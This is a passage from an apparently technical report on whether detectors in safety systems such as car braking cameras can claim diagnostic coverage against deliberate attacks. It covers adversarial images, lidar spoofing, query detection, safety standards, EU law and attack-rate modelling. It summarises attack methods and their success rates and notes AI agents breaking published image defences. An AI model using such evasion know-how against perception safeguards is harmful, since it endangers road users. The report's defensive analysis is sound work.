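An attacker with more skill could take the detector out of a car and study it. Gashi and colleagues think it is not viable to keep the design of their industrial motor controller secret, because attackers can read the documentation and buy a unit for their own laboratory. Cars are harder to analyse. In 2024, Wang, Xie and colleagues knew of no effective general way to reverse engineer commercial sign recognition systems, but a car may stay on the road for 15 years. A single successful extraction would expose every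 car with the same detector.

Cryptographers assume that attackers know everything about a system except the key, which is easy to replace and can differ from car to car. A manufacturer could also replace a detector, but the new one might well miss many of the same inputs. Keeping a detector's design secret is worthwhile because it takes little effort and stops some attackers, but it doesn't justify claiming a specific percentage of diagnostic coverage.

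### Secret random choices

A defender can instead publish the design and keep only a random choice secret. In the game with two detectors, this gave 50% worst-case coverage, provided no attack evaded both.

Lidar makers already use randomness, mainly to prevent interference between lidars. Early spoofing attacks had to predict when the lidar would fire its next pulse, but newer lidars vary the timing at random. Attackers responded by firing so many pulses that they no longer needed to predict the timing. Some lidars also use pulse fingerprinting, in which the lidar sends pulses in pairs with a varying gap and accepts only echoes with the right gap. On two lidars, fingerprinting limited the existing attack to removing about 20% of the points in the target area. Sato and colleagues then fired faster, but only while the lidar was scanning that area, so that their laser could cool down in between.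 They removed 96% of the points on one lidar and 100% on the other.

The gap between pulses works like a very short cryptographic key. On one of these lidars it varies between 250 and 450 nanoseconds, and the attack fired a pulse every 42 nanoseconds. Whatever the gap was, the spacing between some two of the attacker's pulses matched it to within 21 nanoseconds. A more complex pattern would be harder to imitate, but the extra pulses would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

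Attackers deal with an image detector's random choices by averaging over them. They look for one change to the image that works for most of the choices, as Carlini and Wagner did with the detector that switched off random parts of its model. Worst-case coverage then depends on the input that escapes the largest share of the random choices, so randomness gives a defensible number only when the designer can prove that this share is small. For a message authentication code, the designer can show that it is tiny. For image detectors, smoothing gives a comparable bound, but only for small changes. Beyond those, the designer has to search for the worst image, and a failed search does not prove that the detector is safe.

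### Noticing repeated attempts

An attacker who can't copy a model may be able to send it images and learn from its answers. This usually takes thousands of slightly different versions of one image, which a defender can look for.

*AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that converts each image into a list of 512 numbers designed to stay nearly the same when someone alters the image slightly. The detector compares this list with those of earlier images from all users, so opening several accounts doesn't help the attacker. If two lists are too similar, it treats the new image as part of an attack and can return the earlier answer, from which the attacker learns nothing new.

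The AdvQDet paper reports tests of seven attacks on five sets of images. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 90% of the time and needed about 17,700 queries on average. With AdvQDet, none succeeded, and detection took 2.66 queries on average. Attacks that choose less similar queries to avoid detection succeeded about 86% of the time against two older detectors of the same kind, but never against AdvQDet, which detected them after 2.94 queries on average. Even when the attacker knew every detail of the detector, though not of the model it protected, AdvQDet raised an alarm within the first five queries.

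These results are impressive, and they make sense because an attacker who learns from small changes has to send similar images, which makes it harder to progress without setting off the alarm. A company that offers image recognition over the internet could use such a detector to block this kind of search.

An attacker would usually run the search on a substitute model or a copy of the software, so the car's camera would capture only the finished object. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot stop attacks that transfer from another model, because these need no queries to the target. The method would also be hard to use on a car's camera, because consecutive frames are almost identical and ordinary driving would look like an attack.

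If the attacker has a limited number of attempts, the defender can estimate the attacker's overall chance of success if the chance per attempt is also known, as it is for an authentication tag. For an image detector, the chance per attempt is unknown, and it could be close to 100% if the attacker has already searched elsewhere and found an image that evades detection.

### Different sensors and different designs

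A second sensor helps only as much as the software relies on it. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five systems that combine a camera with radar, two of which detect objects. They disturbed recorded data from one sensor at a time. Strong vertical blur, which an attacker might cause by aiming sound at a camera's stabiliser, cut the average precision of both object detectors by 25%. Removing 70% of the radar points cut precision by less than 3%. The systems relied mainly on the camera, so the intact radar could not make up for the blur. Every system was tested with the same blur, and an attack designed for one of them might do more damage.

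The reverse can happen when lidar dominates. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a laser attack on lidar that defeated all eight perception algorithms tested, including some that also used a camera. The car in the braking example avoids this problem by keeping its radar separate as a fallback. But the radar takes over only after the input detector raises an alarm, so it does not help when the attacker evades the detector.

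Gashi and colleagues calculate how much extra effort diversity demands when an attacker has to guess keys. Their motor controller has three channels, and the attacker needs the keys to two of them. Let $\tau$ be the number of guesses divided by the number of possible keys. If the channels share a key, the attacker succeeds with probability $\tau$. If each has its own, the best strategy is to find one key before starting on the next, and for $\tau \le 1$ the probability is about

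$$\frac{\tau^2}{2}.$$

The attacker therefore needs about $\sqrt{2/p}$ times as many guesses as with a shared key to reach a success probability $p$ of up to 50%. That is ten times as many for a 2% chance and about three times as many for a 20% chance, but only twice as many for certain success. Separate keys therefore help most when the attacker has a low chance of finding even a single key.

Gashi and colleagues also consider designs with a serious flaw that the attacker already knows about. If a fraction $q$ of the many available designs have such a flaw and the three channels use different designs, the probability that at least two are flawed is about

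$$3q^2 - 2q^3.$$

With a single design the risk would be $q$, so diversity reduces the risk when $q$ is below one half and increases it when $q$ is above one half.

For well-tested encryption, $q$ should be small. For image detectors it may be close to 1, since none of the ten that Carlini and Wagner attacked withstood an attacker with full access. If $q$ were 0.9 and flaws were independent, the probability that at least two of three detectors are flawed would be 97%, so a majority vote would be worse than one detector. Raising an alarm when any of the three does would be better, because the attacker would have to evade them all. But the probability that all three are flawed would still be 73%, and it is probably higher, since the overlapping blind regions that He and colleagues found suggest that flaws are not independent.

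### Cheaper attacks

Several of these limits protect the defender by making attacks take more work. Someone has to build a substitute model, adapt an attack to an unfamiliar detector or work through a car's software. But the attacker needs to do much of this work only once for all vehicles with the same detector. AI is also reducing the work required. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), AI agents broke 37% of a set of published image defences, and newer models have since overtaken the ones those agents used.

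An estimate that an attack takes an expert six months is therefore useful for deciding how soon to review a defence, but it is not a detection rate. The same is true of estimates of how hard it is to avoid a second sensor or guess which attack will transfer. Among the limits considered here, only a secret random key combined with an enforced cap on attempts gives a probability that holds whatever the attacker sends.

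Cheaper computing also helps attackers guess keys, but the defender can easily compensate. If attackers can make 1,000 times as many guesses, adding ten bits to the key restores the original odds. The designer of an image detector would have to cut the share of objects the detector misses by a factor of 1,000 to get the same effect against a random search.

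## Do the standards let coverage count against attacks?

The main safety standards give no credit for diagnostic coverage against deliberate attacks. They do not explicitly forbid such credit, but their definitions of coverage and the limits of their scope rule it out. Most leave attacks to cybersecurity standards, which have no equivalent figure.

In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A manufacturer can decline a recommendation and still claim conformity. Notes only explain, and technical reports contain no requirements.

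### The third edition of IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the final drafts of parts 1 and 2 of its replacement closed on 13 November 2026. The new edition does not appear to have come out by early December, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date.

The final draft of part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), limits its security requirements to the hazard and risk analysis. Beyond that phase, the series "does not itself provide normative requirements for malevolent action". The draft refers readers who need such requirements to the IEC 62443 series, on industrial control system security, and the ISO/IEC 27000 family, on information security. The disclaimer covered only part 1 in IEC's 2025 draft, but the final draft extends it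 to the whole series, including the parts that explain how to calculate diagnostic coverage.

The security requirement is in clause 7.4.2.3. In the 2010 edition, this clause requires ("shall") engineers to determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including malevolent or unauthorised action. If they find that such action is foreseeable and amounts to a security threat, the clause only recommends ("should") that they analyse the threat. The third edition keeps the requirement in the same clause, and the 2025 draft adds that the analysis covers all relevant phases of the system's life.

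If a camera stops a robot arm when a person comes near, engineers would have to consider under this clause that someone might deceive the camera on purpose. The clause doesn't specify how to prevent this or how much credit to give a detector.

The 2025 draft also called it "essential" to take protective measures in every relevant phase once an assessment found a foreseeable cybersecurity risk. The scope published with the final draft omits that sentence.

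IEC's 2026 draft of part 2, which covers hardware, introduces requirements on diagnostic functions (clause 7.4.12) and common cause failures (Annex E). Both matter under attack, since a voltage glitch can disturb two lockstep cores at once. But part 2 has the same disclaimer about malevolent action, so meeting the new requirements wouldn't extend a coverage figure to deliberate glitches.

Machine learning poses a further obstacle because an adversarial input exploits a systematic fault in the trained model, and the 2025 draft still states that the probability of systematic failures generally cannot be quantified. Even if such an input arose by accident, it would have no obvious place in the hardware calculation.

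### Criticism of the new edition

Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist who had worked on other parts of the edition, warned in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (2022) that many people would be unhappy with the treatment of cybersecurity because it was "essentially completely left out". He had reduced his involvement in 2019 over this issue. He blamed engineers' superficial knowledge of cybersecurity and large companies' efforts to avoid liability.

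His criticism concerned an early draft, but the final scope has the same basic limit. "Completely" is a little strong, given clause 7.4.2.3. There is a reasonable case for leaving security to specialists, because attacks change faster than a standard whose last edition is 16 years old. But the handover is weak, because an engineer can identify a malicious cause of a hazard, refer it to the security team and finish the coverage calculation without knowing whether anyone has dealt with the cause.

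Omitting attacks from the coverage rules at least avoids false assurance, and is probably better than letting manufacturers count them as another failure mode.

### Malicious inputs in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI in safety functions, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. Clause 8.5 distinguishes malicious inputs that break the software from those that mislead the model.

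Some inputs break the software, for example by writing more data into a block of memory than it can hold. The report leaves these attacks to ordinary IT security standards. Other inputs mislead the model, so the software runs correctly but produces a wrong answer. For these inputs, the report warns that best practice and existing standards for non-AI systems "are not sufficient".

According to a note, the report deals with achieving functional safety even when there is an AI-specific security threat, but it "does not address how malevolent action arising from a cyber security threat is controlled". These two statements are compatible if the designer's task is to keep the system safe whatever the model outputs. For instance, a speed limit enforced by separate hardware still works when someone has fooled the camera.

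The report recommends supervision functions that take over when they detect a safety problem. It also discusses defences specific to machine learning, such as MagNet, which tries to detect adversarial images and restore them. It notes that MagNet has failed in some scenarios and that combining different models does not always help. Where a defence alters the input at random, the report calls for testing the defence with an attack that optimises over many random alterations. This is sensible advice about adaptive attackers, but the clause gives no detection rate that a defence must reach and no way to convert a detection rate into diagnostic coverage.

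Designers also have to consider who might attack and who would be hurt. The report allows them to omit protection in some cases where the only possible victims are the possible attackers. That exception would not help a car maker, since an attack could hurt a pedestrian.

One passage does allow an ordinary coverage claim. According to the report, hardware failures or noise can also shift a model's output considerably, although adversarial changes are typically not random. A detector could therefore have a well-supported coverage figure for sensor noise but none for noise an attacker has designed.

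### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO and IEC are turning this guidance into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can contain requirements. It has three parts:

- **Part 1, requirements.** The abstract in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute, covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI systems, and AI used to develop safety functions. It doesn't mention security.
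- **Part 2, guidance.** The proposed scope, in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, includes "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety of an AI system".
- **Part 3, examples.** The comment period on a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

None of the three parts appears to have been published, so the final text could still change. But these descriptions place security in the guidance, which makes a requirement on how to credit a detector against attacks look unlikely.

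The new IEC 61508 will depend on TS 22440 for some AI technology. TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing functional safety standards, class II needs additional measures to do so, and for class III no adequate set of measures is known. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 covers class I directly, but class II only in combination with TS 22440. TR 5469 discusses the testing of trained models mainly under class II. If the new IEC 61508 comes out first, engineers who want to apply it to a neural network will have to wait for TS 22440.

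### Who deals with attacks on a car?

For road vehicles, separate standards cover different causes of harm. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and its hardware part uses diagnostic coverage. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera produces poor images in low sun. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity.

ISO's newer *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. An output insufficiency is a wrong or inadequate answer from a model that is running as designed. The document's scope does not list attacks as a cause. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, 14 months after publishing it.

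The table applies this division to the braking camera. The last column is an interpretation of the scopes and definitions.

| Event | Main document | Can it count towards diagnostic coverage? |
|---|---|---|
| A neutron flips a bit in the detector's memory | ISO 26262 | Yes |
| Low sun hides an obstacle | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Not as a hardware failure, though engineers can measure a detection rate |
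| Someone flips the same bit with a laser | ISO/SAE 21434 | No |
| Someone leaves a specially shaped cone on the road | ISO/SAE 21434, if the engineers treat it as a cyberattack | No |

ISO 26262 requires companies to keep functional safety and cybersecurity teams in communication, and an informative annex suggests how they can work together. It doesn't tell them to add attacks to the failure rates. ISO/SAE 21434 requires manufacturers to analyse threats, including those that could injure people, and to rate each attack by how feasible it is. It sets no minimum share of attacks that a defence must detect, and its method defines no role for ISO 26262 coverage values.

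The shaped cone is hard to classify because the person who leaves it does not break into the car or alter its data, and may look more like a vandal than a hacker. Engineers can bring the cone under ISO/SAE 21434 by treating the car's correct perception of the road as something to protect. If they consider only networks and software, the attack may go unanalysed. The safety team can still study the model's weakness as an output insufficiency, but they would give the cone almost no weight if they judged it by how often such objects appear by chance.

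*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) found that automotive standards lagged behind general AI standards in recognising how much a system's safety depends on data. It describes out-of-distribution detection as a way to check, while the car is driving, that the assumptions built into the training data still hold. An input detector is useful for this check, which requires no claim about attackers.

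### Safety inside a protected environment

Both drafts of IEC 61508 refer to IEC TR 63069 for guidance on coordinating safety and security. That document's central idea is the security environment, an area in which all the necessary security measures are in place and working. Engineers first define this environment and protect it from outside threats, then assess safety inside it, assuming the protection is effective.

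This suits a factory network well, because an authentication code can keep out an attacker's messages, so the CRC only has to detect accidental errors. EN 50159 uses similar reasoning for networks that outsiders have a negligible chance of entering.

The idea works less well for the braking camera, because anyone beside the road can put something in front of the lens. Engineers can protect the wiring, memory and software, but the scene in front of the camera stays outside the boundary. Relying on the input detector to protect this boundary would be circular, because the detector's coverage figure is valid only in an environment without attackers, and the environment would be free of attackers only if the detector caught them. Engineers would need separate evidence that the detector withstands attacks.

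Ladkin called TR 63069 "awful" and reported a proposal in 2022 to turn it into a technical specification with few changes. The 2026 drafts still cite it as a technical report, so its guidance is not binding.

### Duties under European law

European law covers attacks more fully than the safety standards do. The EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems that resist both faults and attacks, but the European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the two duties in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised people who try to exploit vulnerabilities, including, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks such as adversarial examples.

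*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) relates these duties to the distinction in machine learning research between adversarial robustness and non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns changes in the data. Article 15 also requires providers to state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it sets no detection rate for attacks and doesn't mention diagnostic coverage.

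CEN-CENELEC is preparing a European standard to support paragraph 5. The May 2026 draft, *Artificial intelligence*, has sections on adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. It offers no guarantee against all possible attacks. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a *small* perturbation, which would not obviously include the shaped cone. It defines model evasion more broadly, as any attack that changes a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

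The main law for machines is the Machinery Regulation, consolidated by the European Union (2026). Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III requires safety-critical software and data to be protected against accidental or intentional corruption. Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. A separate point in the same section covers hardware and software faults.

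The rules for protective devices are narrower. They require moving parts to stop, or be unable to start, if one of the device's components fails or is missing. A camera deceived with a printed pattern has no failed component, so this fail-safe design would not stop the robot arm. The general duty in section 1.2.1 could still apply. But IEC 62061 (IEC, 2021), the functional safety standard for machine control systems, won't supply the evidence, because it leaves specific security measures to a technical report, IEC TR 63074.

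The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both laws in July 2026 and changed the application dates. The date for the Machinery Regulation itself comes from EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an account by a French organisation that works on occupational risks.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, including malicious attempts | From 20 January 2027 |
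| Article 15 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act, such as some safety components of critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15 for high-risk AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The amendment removed machines from the direct scope of Article 15. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. For up to 18 months, manufacturers of AI-controlled machines will therefore have a general duty to make them withstand malicious attempts, but no specific rule on adversarial examples. EUROGIP notes that the amendment's effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

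Article 15 does not apply directly to the braking camera either. Cars have their own approval rules, and the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adds to them. This requirement has applied since 27 July 2026.

### Why there is no ban to cite

No sentence in these scopes and definitions prohibits a coverage claim against attackers. An assessor who objects to such a claim has to argue from the definition of diagnostic coverage, which mentions only hardware failures. An attack on a model's input is not a hardware failure, and nobody has established a rate for such attacks, so the claimed percentage is not diagnostic coverage in the standard's sense.

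Deliberately injected hardware faults are a less clear case, because they may affect the chip in exactly the same way as random faults. The objection to counting coverage against them is that the failure rates describe only faults that arise by chance.

Because the limit concerns scope, a manufacturer may still report how often a detector stopped attacks in testing. The result can be useful to the security team if the report also states the attacker's knowledge, means and number of attempts. But under these standards, the manufacturer cannot call the result diagnostic coverage or use it to reduce the residual failure rate.

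The gap may last, because different committees write the two sets of documents. Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026), in *Review of EU and international standards*, collected 886 published and draft standards for a project on the security of AI in safety-critical applications. The standards came from five committees on AI, information security and testing, none of them responsible for IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. They studied two standards closely, both on assessing the robustness of neural networks. An engineer who selected standards the same way could learn a lot about testing a detector without ever seeing the definition of diagnostic coverage.

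## Can attacks be given a rate and added to the failure calculation?

The safety standards leave attacks out of diagnostic coverage, but a manufacturer may still want a single number for how often a car will miss a danger. The obvious way to get one is to add an attack term to the residual rate:

$$\lambda_{\text{undetected}} = \lambda_{\text{random}}(1 - DC) + \lambda_{\text{attack}}(1 - c_{\text{attack}})$$

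Here $\lambda_{\text{attack}}$ is the rate of attack attempts and $c_{\text{attack}}$ is the share the detector catches. In the braking example, the detector misses 5.2 accidental dangers per million hours. The table adds attacks at two assumed rates, with all figures per million hours.

| Attack attempts | Assumed $c_{\text{attack}}$ | Successful attacks | Total undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 0.052 | 5.25 |
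| 1 | 0% | 1 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 94.8% | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 0% | 100 | 105.2 |

If every attacker has found an object that the detector misses, the true $c_{\text{attack}}$ is zero, and using the ordinary 94.8% instead underestimates the rate of successful attacks by a factor of about 19. At one attempt per million hours, accidents dominate and correcting the coverage figure raises the total by only 18%, but at 100 attempts per million hours it raises the total tenfold. The engineer therefore needs to know $\lambda_{\text{attack}}$, which no component database lists.

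### Why attack rates change

A chip's failure rate doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of it, but attackers may react to the defender's estimates. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) describe an attacker who avoids the attack the defender ranks as most likely, expecting strong defences there, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker, unsure what will work, picks the attack the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, which makes the ranking come true. If the car maker published its coverage table, attackers would see from the 60% for unusual objects which class to use.

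Attacks also become easier once they are published. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, allow up to six months for the first attacker to defeat a car computer's start-up check with an electromagnetic pulse, and a week for a follower who copies the published procedure.

One published attack can affect a whole fleet. Suppose a million cars each drive 400 hours a year. At one attempt per million hours, the fleet faces 400 attempts a year on average. If the attempts were independent, like component failures, the total would stay between about 360 and 440 in most years.

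Now suppose someone publishes a working attack once a decade and 4,000 people copy it within a month. The long-run average is still 400 a year. But after nine quiet years, an engineer who assumed the attempts were independent would conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.0008 per million hours, less than a thousandth of the true average. Once published, the attack would work on every car with the same detector until the manufacturer changed the software.

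### Effort in place of time

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, wanted a security measure that would predict how a system performs under attack, as a failure rate does for reliability. They saw that time was the wrong variable, because a weak system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, including money, time, skill and any preparation done elsewhere. If $E$ is the effort needed for the next breach, then

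$$R(e) = P(E > e)$$

is the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort $e$.

The attack term has two parts, the effort that attackers spend per hour and the number of breaches per unit of effort. Littlewood and colleagues study only the second, which they consider the more natural property of a system. Engineers similarly judge a nuclear reactor's protection system by how often it fails when needed, because the system has no control over how often the reactor needs it.

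In the simplest reliability model, the chance of failure in the next hour is always the same. An attacker's chance of success probably isn't constant. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so success becomes less likely over time. But they also learn from failure, which makes success more likely. Someone who has ruled out $m$ of $n$ possible passwords has a $1/(n-m)$ chance with the next guess, and could sell the list of failures to another attacker. Littlewood and colleagues thought these tendencies might roughly cancel out, but left the question to experiments. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, followed up with two experiments on the problems of measuring effort and reward.

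Littlewood and colleagues themselves raise the serious objection that many breaches may follow the first with little extra effort. At 99.99% coverage, a random search for a missed object takes 10,000 tests on average, but if 4,000 people then copy the object, the average falls to 2.5 tests per successful attack, the same as for a lone attacker at 60% coverage. The effort to the first breach is still worth estimating, but converting it into a breach rate requires knowing how far the attack will spread.

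Attackers also invent methods that nobody had listed. Littlewood and colleagues replied that nature produces unforeseen inputs too, and that these look much like new attacks to a system's owner. But attackers, unlike nature, repeat a method because it worked. A braking system is not a promising place to start estimating attack rates. Littlewood and colleagues recommended starting with systems that have modest security requirements, since only those suffer enough breaches to study.

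### The case against attack probabilities

The attack term closely resembles the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence", which the US Department of Homeland Security has used to set priorities against terrorism. Threat is the probability of an attack, and vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that such methods can be a poor guide to where defences would reduce risk most.

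One problem is that the factors may be correlated. Suppose the braking detector misses nothing on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth, when the sun is low, it misses 52% of dangerous objects. Its average miss rate is 5.2%. Attackers who make one attempt per million hours, on random days, succeed an average of 0.052 times per million hours. If they make as many attempts but wait for low sun, they succeed 0.52 times. Brown and Cox likewise point out that the probability that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs" depends on what the attacker was waiting for.

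Records of past attacks don't necessarily solve the problem. In an invented example, Brown and Cox give the success rates of two kinds of attack, A and B, by elite and ordinary attackers.

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both groups, and A only looks more dangerous in the bottom row because elite attackers usually chose it. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against A. If the new defences made everyone switch to B, and the success rates within each group stayed the same, overall success would rise from 29% to 49%. A car maker that estimated $c_{\text{attack}}$ from past incidents could make the same mistake.

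Ezell and colleagues defended the standard approach in 2010, arguing that every probability depends on the analyst's knowledge, for terrorism and earthquakes alike. Ezell added in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that an alternative would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

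They are right about the logic, though a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misleads in practice. They propose instead listing the attack probabilities that the attacker's possible knowledge could produce, then choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. This avoids relying on one guess, but someone still has to decide which possibilities to include.

In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, so under the standard analysis, the whole budget goes to defending against B. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work and switches to A if it won't, that choice would save an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget would save 576,000.

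### Modelling the attacker's decision

Adversarial risk analysis, which Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks introduced in 2009, still uses probabilities but derives them from a model of how the attacker chooses. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with classical game theory, which usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, even though attackers try to conceal theirs.

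The defender treats the attacker's aims and beliefs as uncertain quantities. Let $\Psi_A(d,a)$ be the attacker's expected benefit from attack $a$ against defence $d$. It is random because the defender doesn't know what the attacker values. If the attacker can see the defence and picks the best attack, then

$$p(a \mid d) = \Pr\left(a = \arg\max_{a'} \Psi_A(d,a')\right).$$

A computer can sample thousands of possible attackers, work out what each would do, and count how often each attack comes up. The defender repeats this for every available defence and chooses the one with the best expected outcome.

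Suppose the reward for attacking the braking camera is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5 times the attacker's costs. People attack if the reward multiplied by the chance of success exceeds their costs. The last column shows the prediction from a fixed attack rate.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Share who attack | Successes per 100 potential attackers | Prediction with a fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
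| 100% | 80% | 80 | 80 |
| 40% | 50% | 20 | 32 |
| 20% | 0% | 0 | 16 |

A better defence deters attacks as well as stopping them, so treating $\lambda_{\text{attack}}$ as a constant in the combined formula leaves out deterrence. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) models accidents and attacks together, treating accidents as chance events and attacks as the attacker's decisions. This is sounder than adding two fixed rates.

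The results depend heavily on inputs that are hard to estimate. If the reward could be up to 50 times the costs, the last two rows would show 38 and 18 successes instead of 20 and 0, and the deterrence would almost vanish. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of each attack is the hardest quantity to obtain. The defender may also have to model what the attacker thinks the defender will do, and so on.

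In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua stop this chain when the defender has no more information to add, then test whether the final guess affects the answer. Their example is about undercover marshals on aircraft. The defender assigns an 80% probability to the hijackers being able to analyse the defender's decision, and models the reasoning of such hijackers in detail. For the other kind of hijacker, the defender has no information about such reasoning and directly estimates what the hijackers expect.

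Analysts have a good answer to the complaint that they don't know the attacker's mind, because they can represent their ignorance as a range. A range doesn't help with an attack that nobody has thought of, since the model includes only the attacks analysts have listed. Before researchers built a single object that fooled both camera and lidar, a model of attacks on cars might well have left out that kind of attack.

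### Feasibility ratings in ISO/SAE 21434

The automotive cybersecurity standard assesses how feasible an attack is instead of estimating how often it will occur. One of its example methods gives points for five requirements, with more points for a harder attack. The table shows the scale, as Breier and Hou reproduce it, and a rating from *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026). The attack in that paper feeds a lane-keeping system slightly false position readings over the car's internal network.

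| Requirement | Range of points | Lane-keeping attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (more than six months) | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | 0 (layperson) to 8 (several experts) | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 (public) to 11 (strictly confidential) | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made types) | Standard: 0 |

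The total is 8, so feasibility is high. Totals up to 13 count as high, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low. Engineers then combine the rating with the severity of the harm to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

These ratings are ordinal, so they rank attacks without measuring how much more feasible one is than another. Suppose an engineer uses them as attack rates to compare two designs. Design X has high feasibility and misses 20% of attacks, while design Y has medium feasibility and misses 30%. If high counts as 4 and medium as 3, X scores 0.8 and Y scores 0.9, so X looks safer. If high counts as 10 instead, X scores 2.0 and Y looks safer. Both numberings preserve the order, and the standard gives no reason to treat either as a frequency.

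The feasibility ratings also have no unit of time. An easy attack that nobody wants to carry out has high feasibility and a rate of zero. Attacks with the same rating can also differ in difficulty. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) gives a high feasibility rating to an attack that takes an expert 14 days, and would give the same rating to one that a layperson could finish in an afternoon.

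The rating can depend more on the assumed attacker than on the product. Breier and Hou give the electromagnetic attack a very low rating for the person who discovers it. For people who repeat it later, the rating is high for someone with a spare unit in a laboratory, medium for someone in a workshop and low for a thief. Under two of the standard's three example methods, every attack that requires physical access gets a very low rating, however weak the component is.

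ud din and Ahmed object that the risk value takes no account of detection. Their lane-keeping attack and a crude attack with random data both scored 5, although in simulation the best monitor flagged 2.4% of the samples in one case and 99.9% in the other. They took an example formula from the standard, $R = 1 + I \cdot F$, where $I$ stands for impact and $F$ for feasibility, and multiplied $I \cdot F$ by the share of samples that the best monitor did not flag. The scores became 4.91 and 1.01.

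The change separates attacks that the standard treats as equal, but the result is still a score, which cannot be added to failures per hour. The share of flagged samples isn't the share of attacks stopped, because one early alarm might stop an attack. The measured share also applies only to the attack tested.

### Calculations that do not need a known attack rate

An engineer who doesn't know $\lambda_{\text{attack}}$ can still calculate how large it would have to be to matter. In the braking example, if the detector caught no attacks, successful attacks would outnumber the accidental dangerous failures it missed above 5.2 attempts per million hours. If it caught 94.8% of attacks, the threshold would be 100 attempts per million hours.

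The same approach helps in choosing between improvements. Suppose one upgrade raises detection of accidental unusual objects from 60% to 80%, which prevents two misses per million hours but doesn't stop an attacker who searches for objects the system still misses. Another stops half of all attacks, whatever the attacker does, and has no effect on accidents. The second prevents more misses if attackers make more than four attempts per million hours. If every plausible estimate is above four, or every one is below, a more precise estimate would not change the choice. Brown and Cox make this point about information in general. If some estimates are above four and others below, the calculation at least shows that the disagreement is about whether the attack rate exceeds four.

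Engineers can use feasibility ratings to rank some attacks without any arithmetic. Breier and Hou say that one attack dominates another if it can cause all the harm the other can and is no harder on any of the five requirements. For example, reading a key through an open debugging port dominates recovering it from the chip's power consumption. However many points each requirement gets, the engineer should close the port first and then reassess the other attack.

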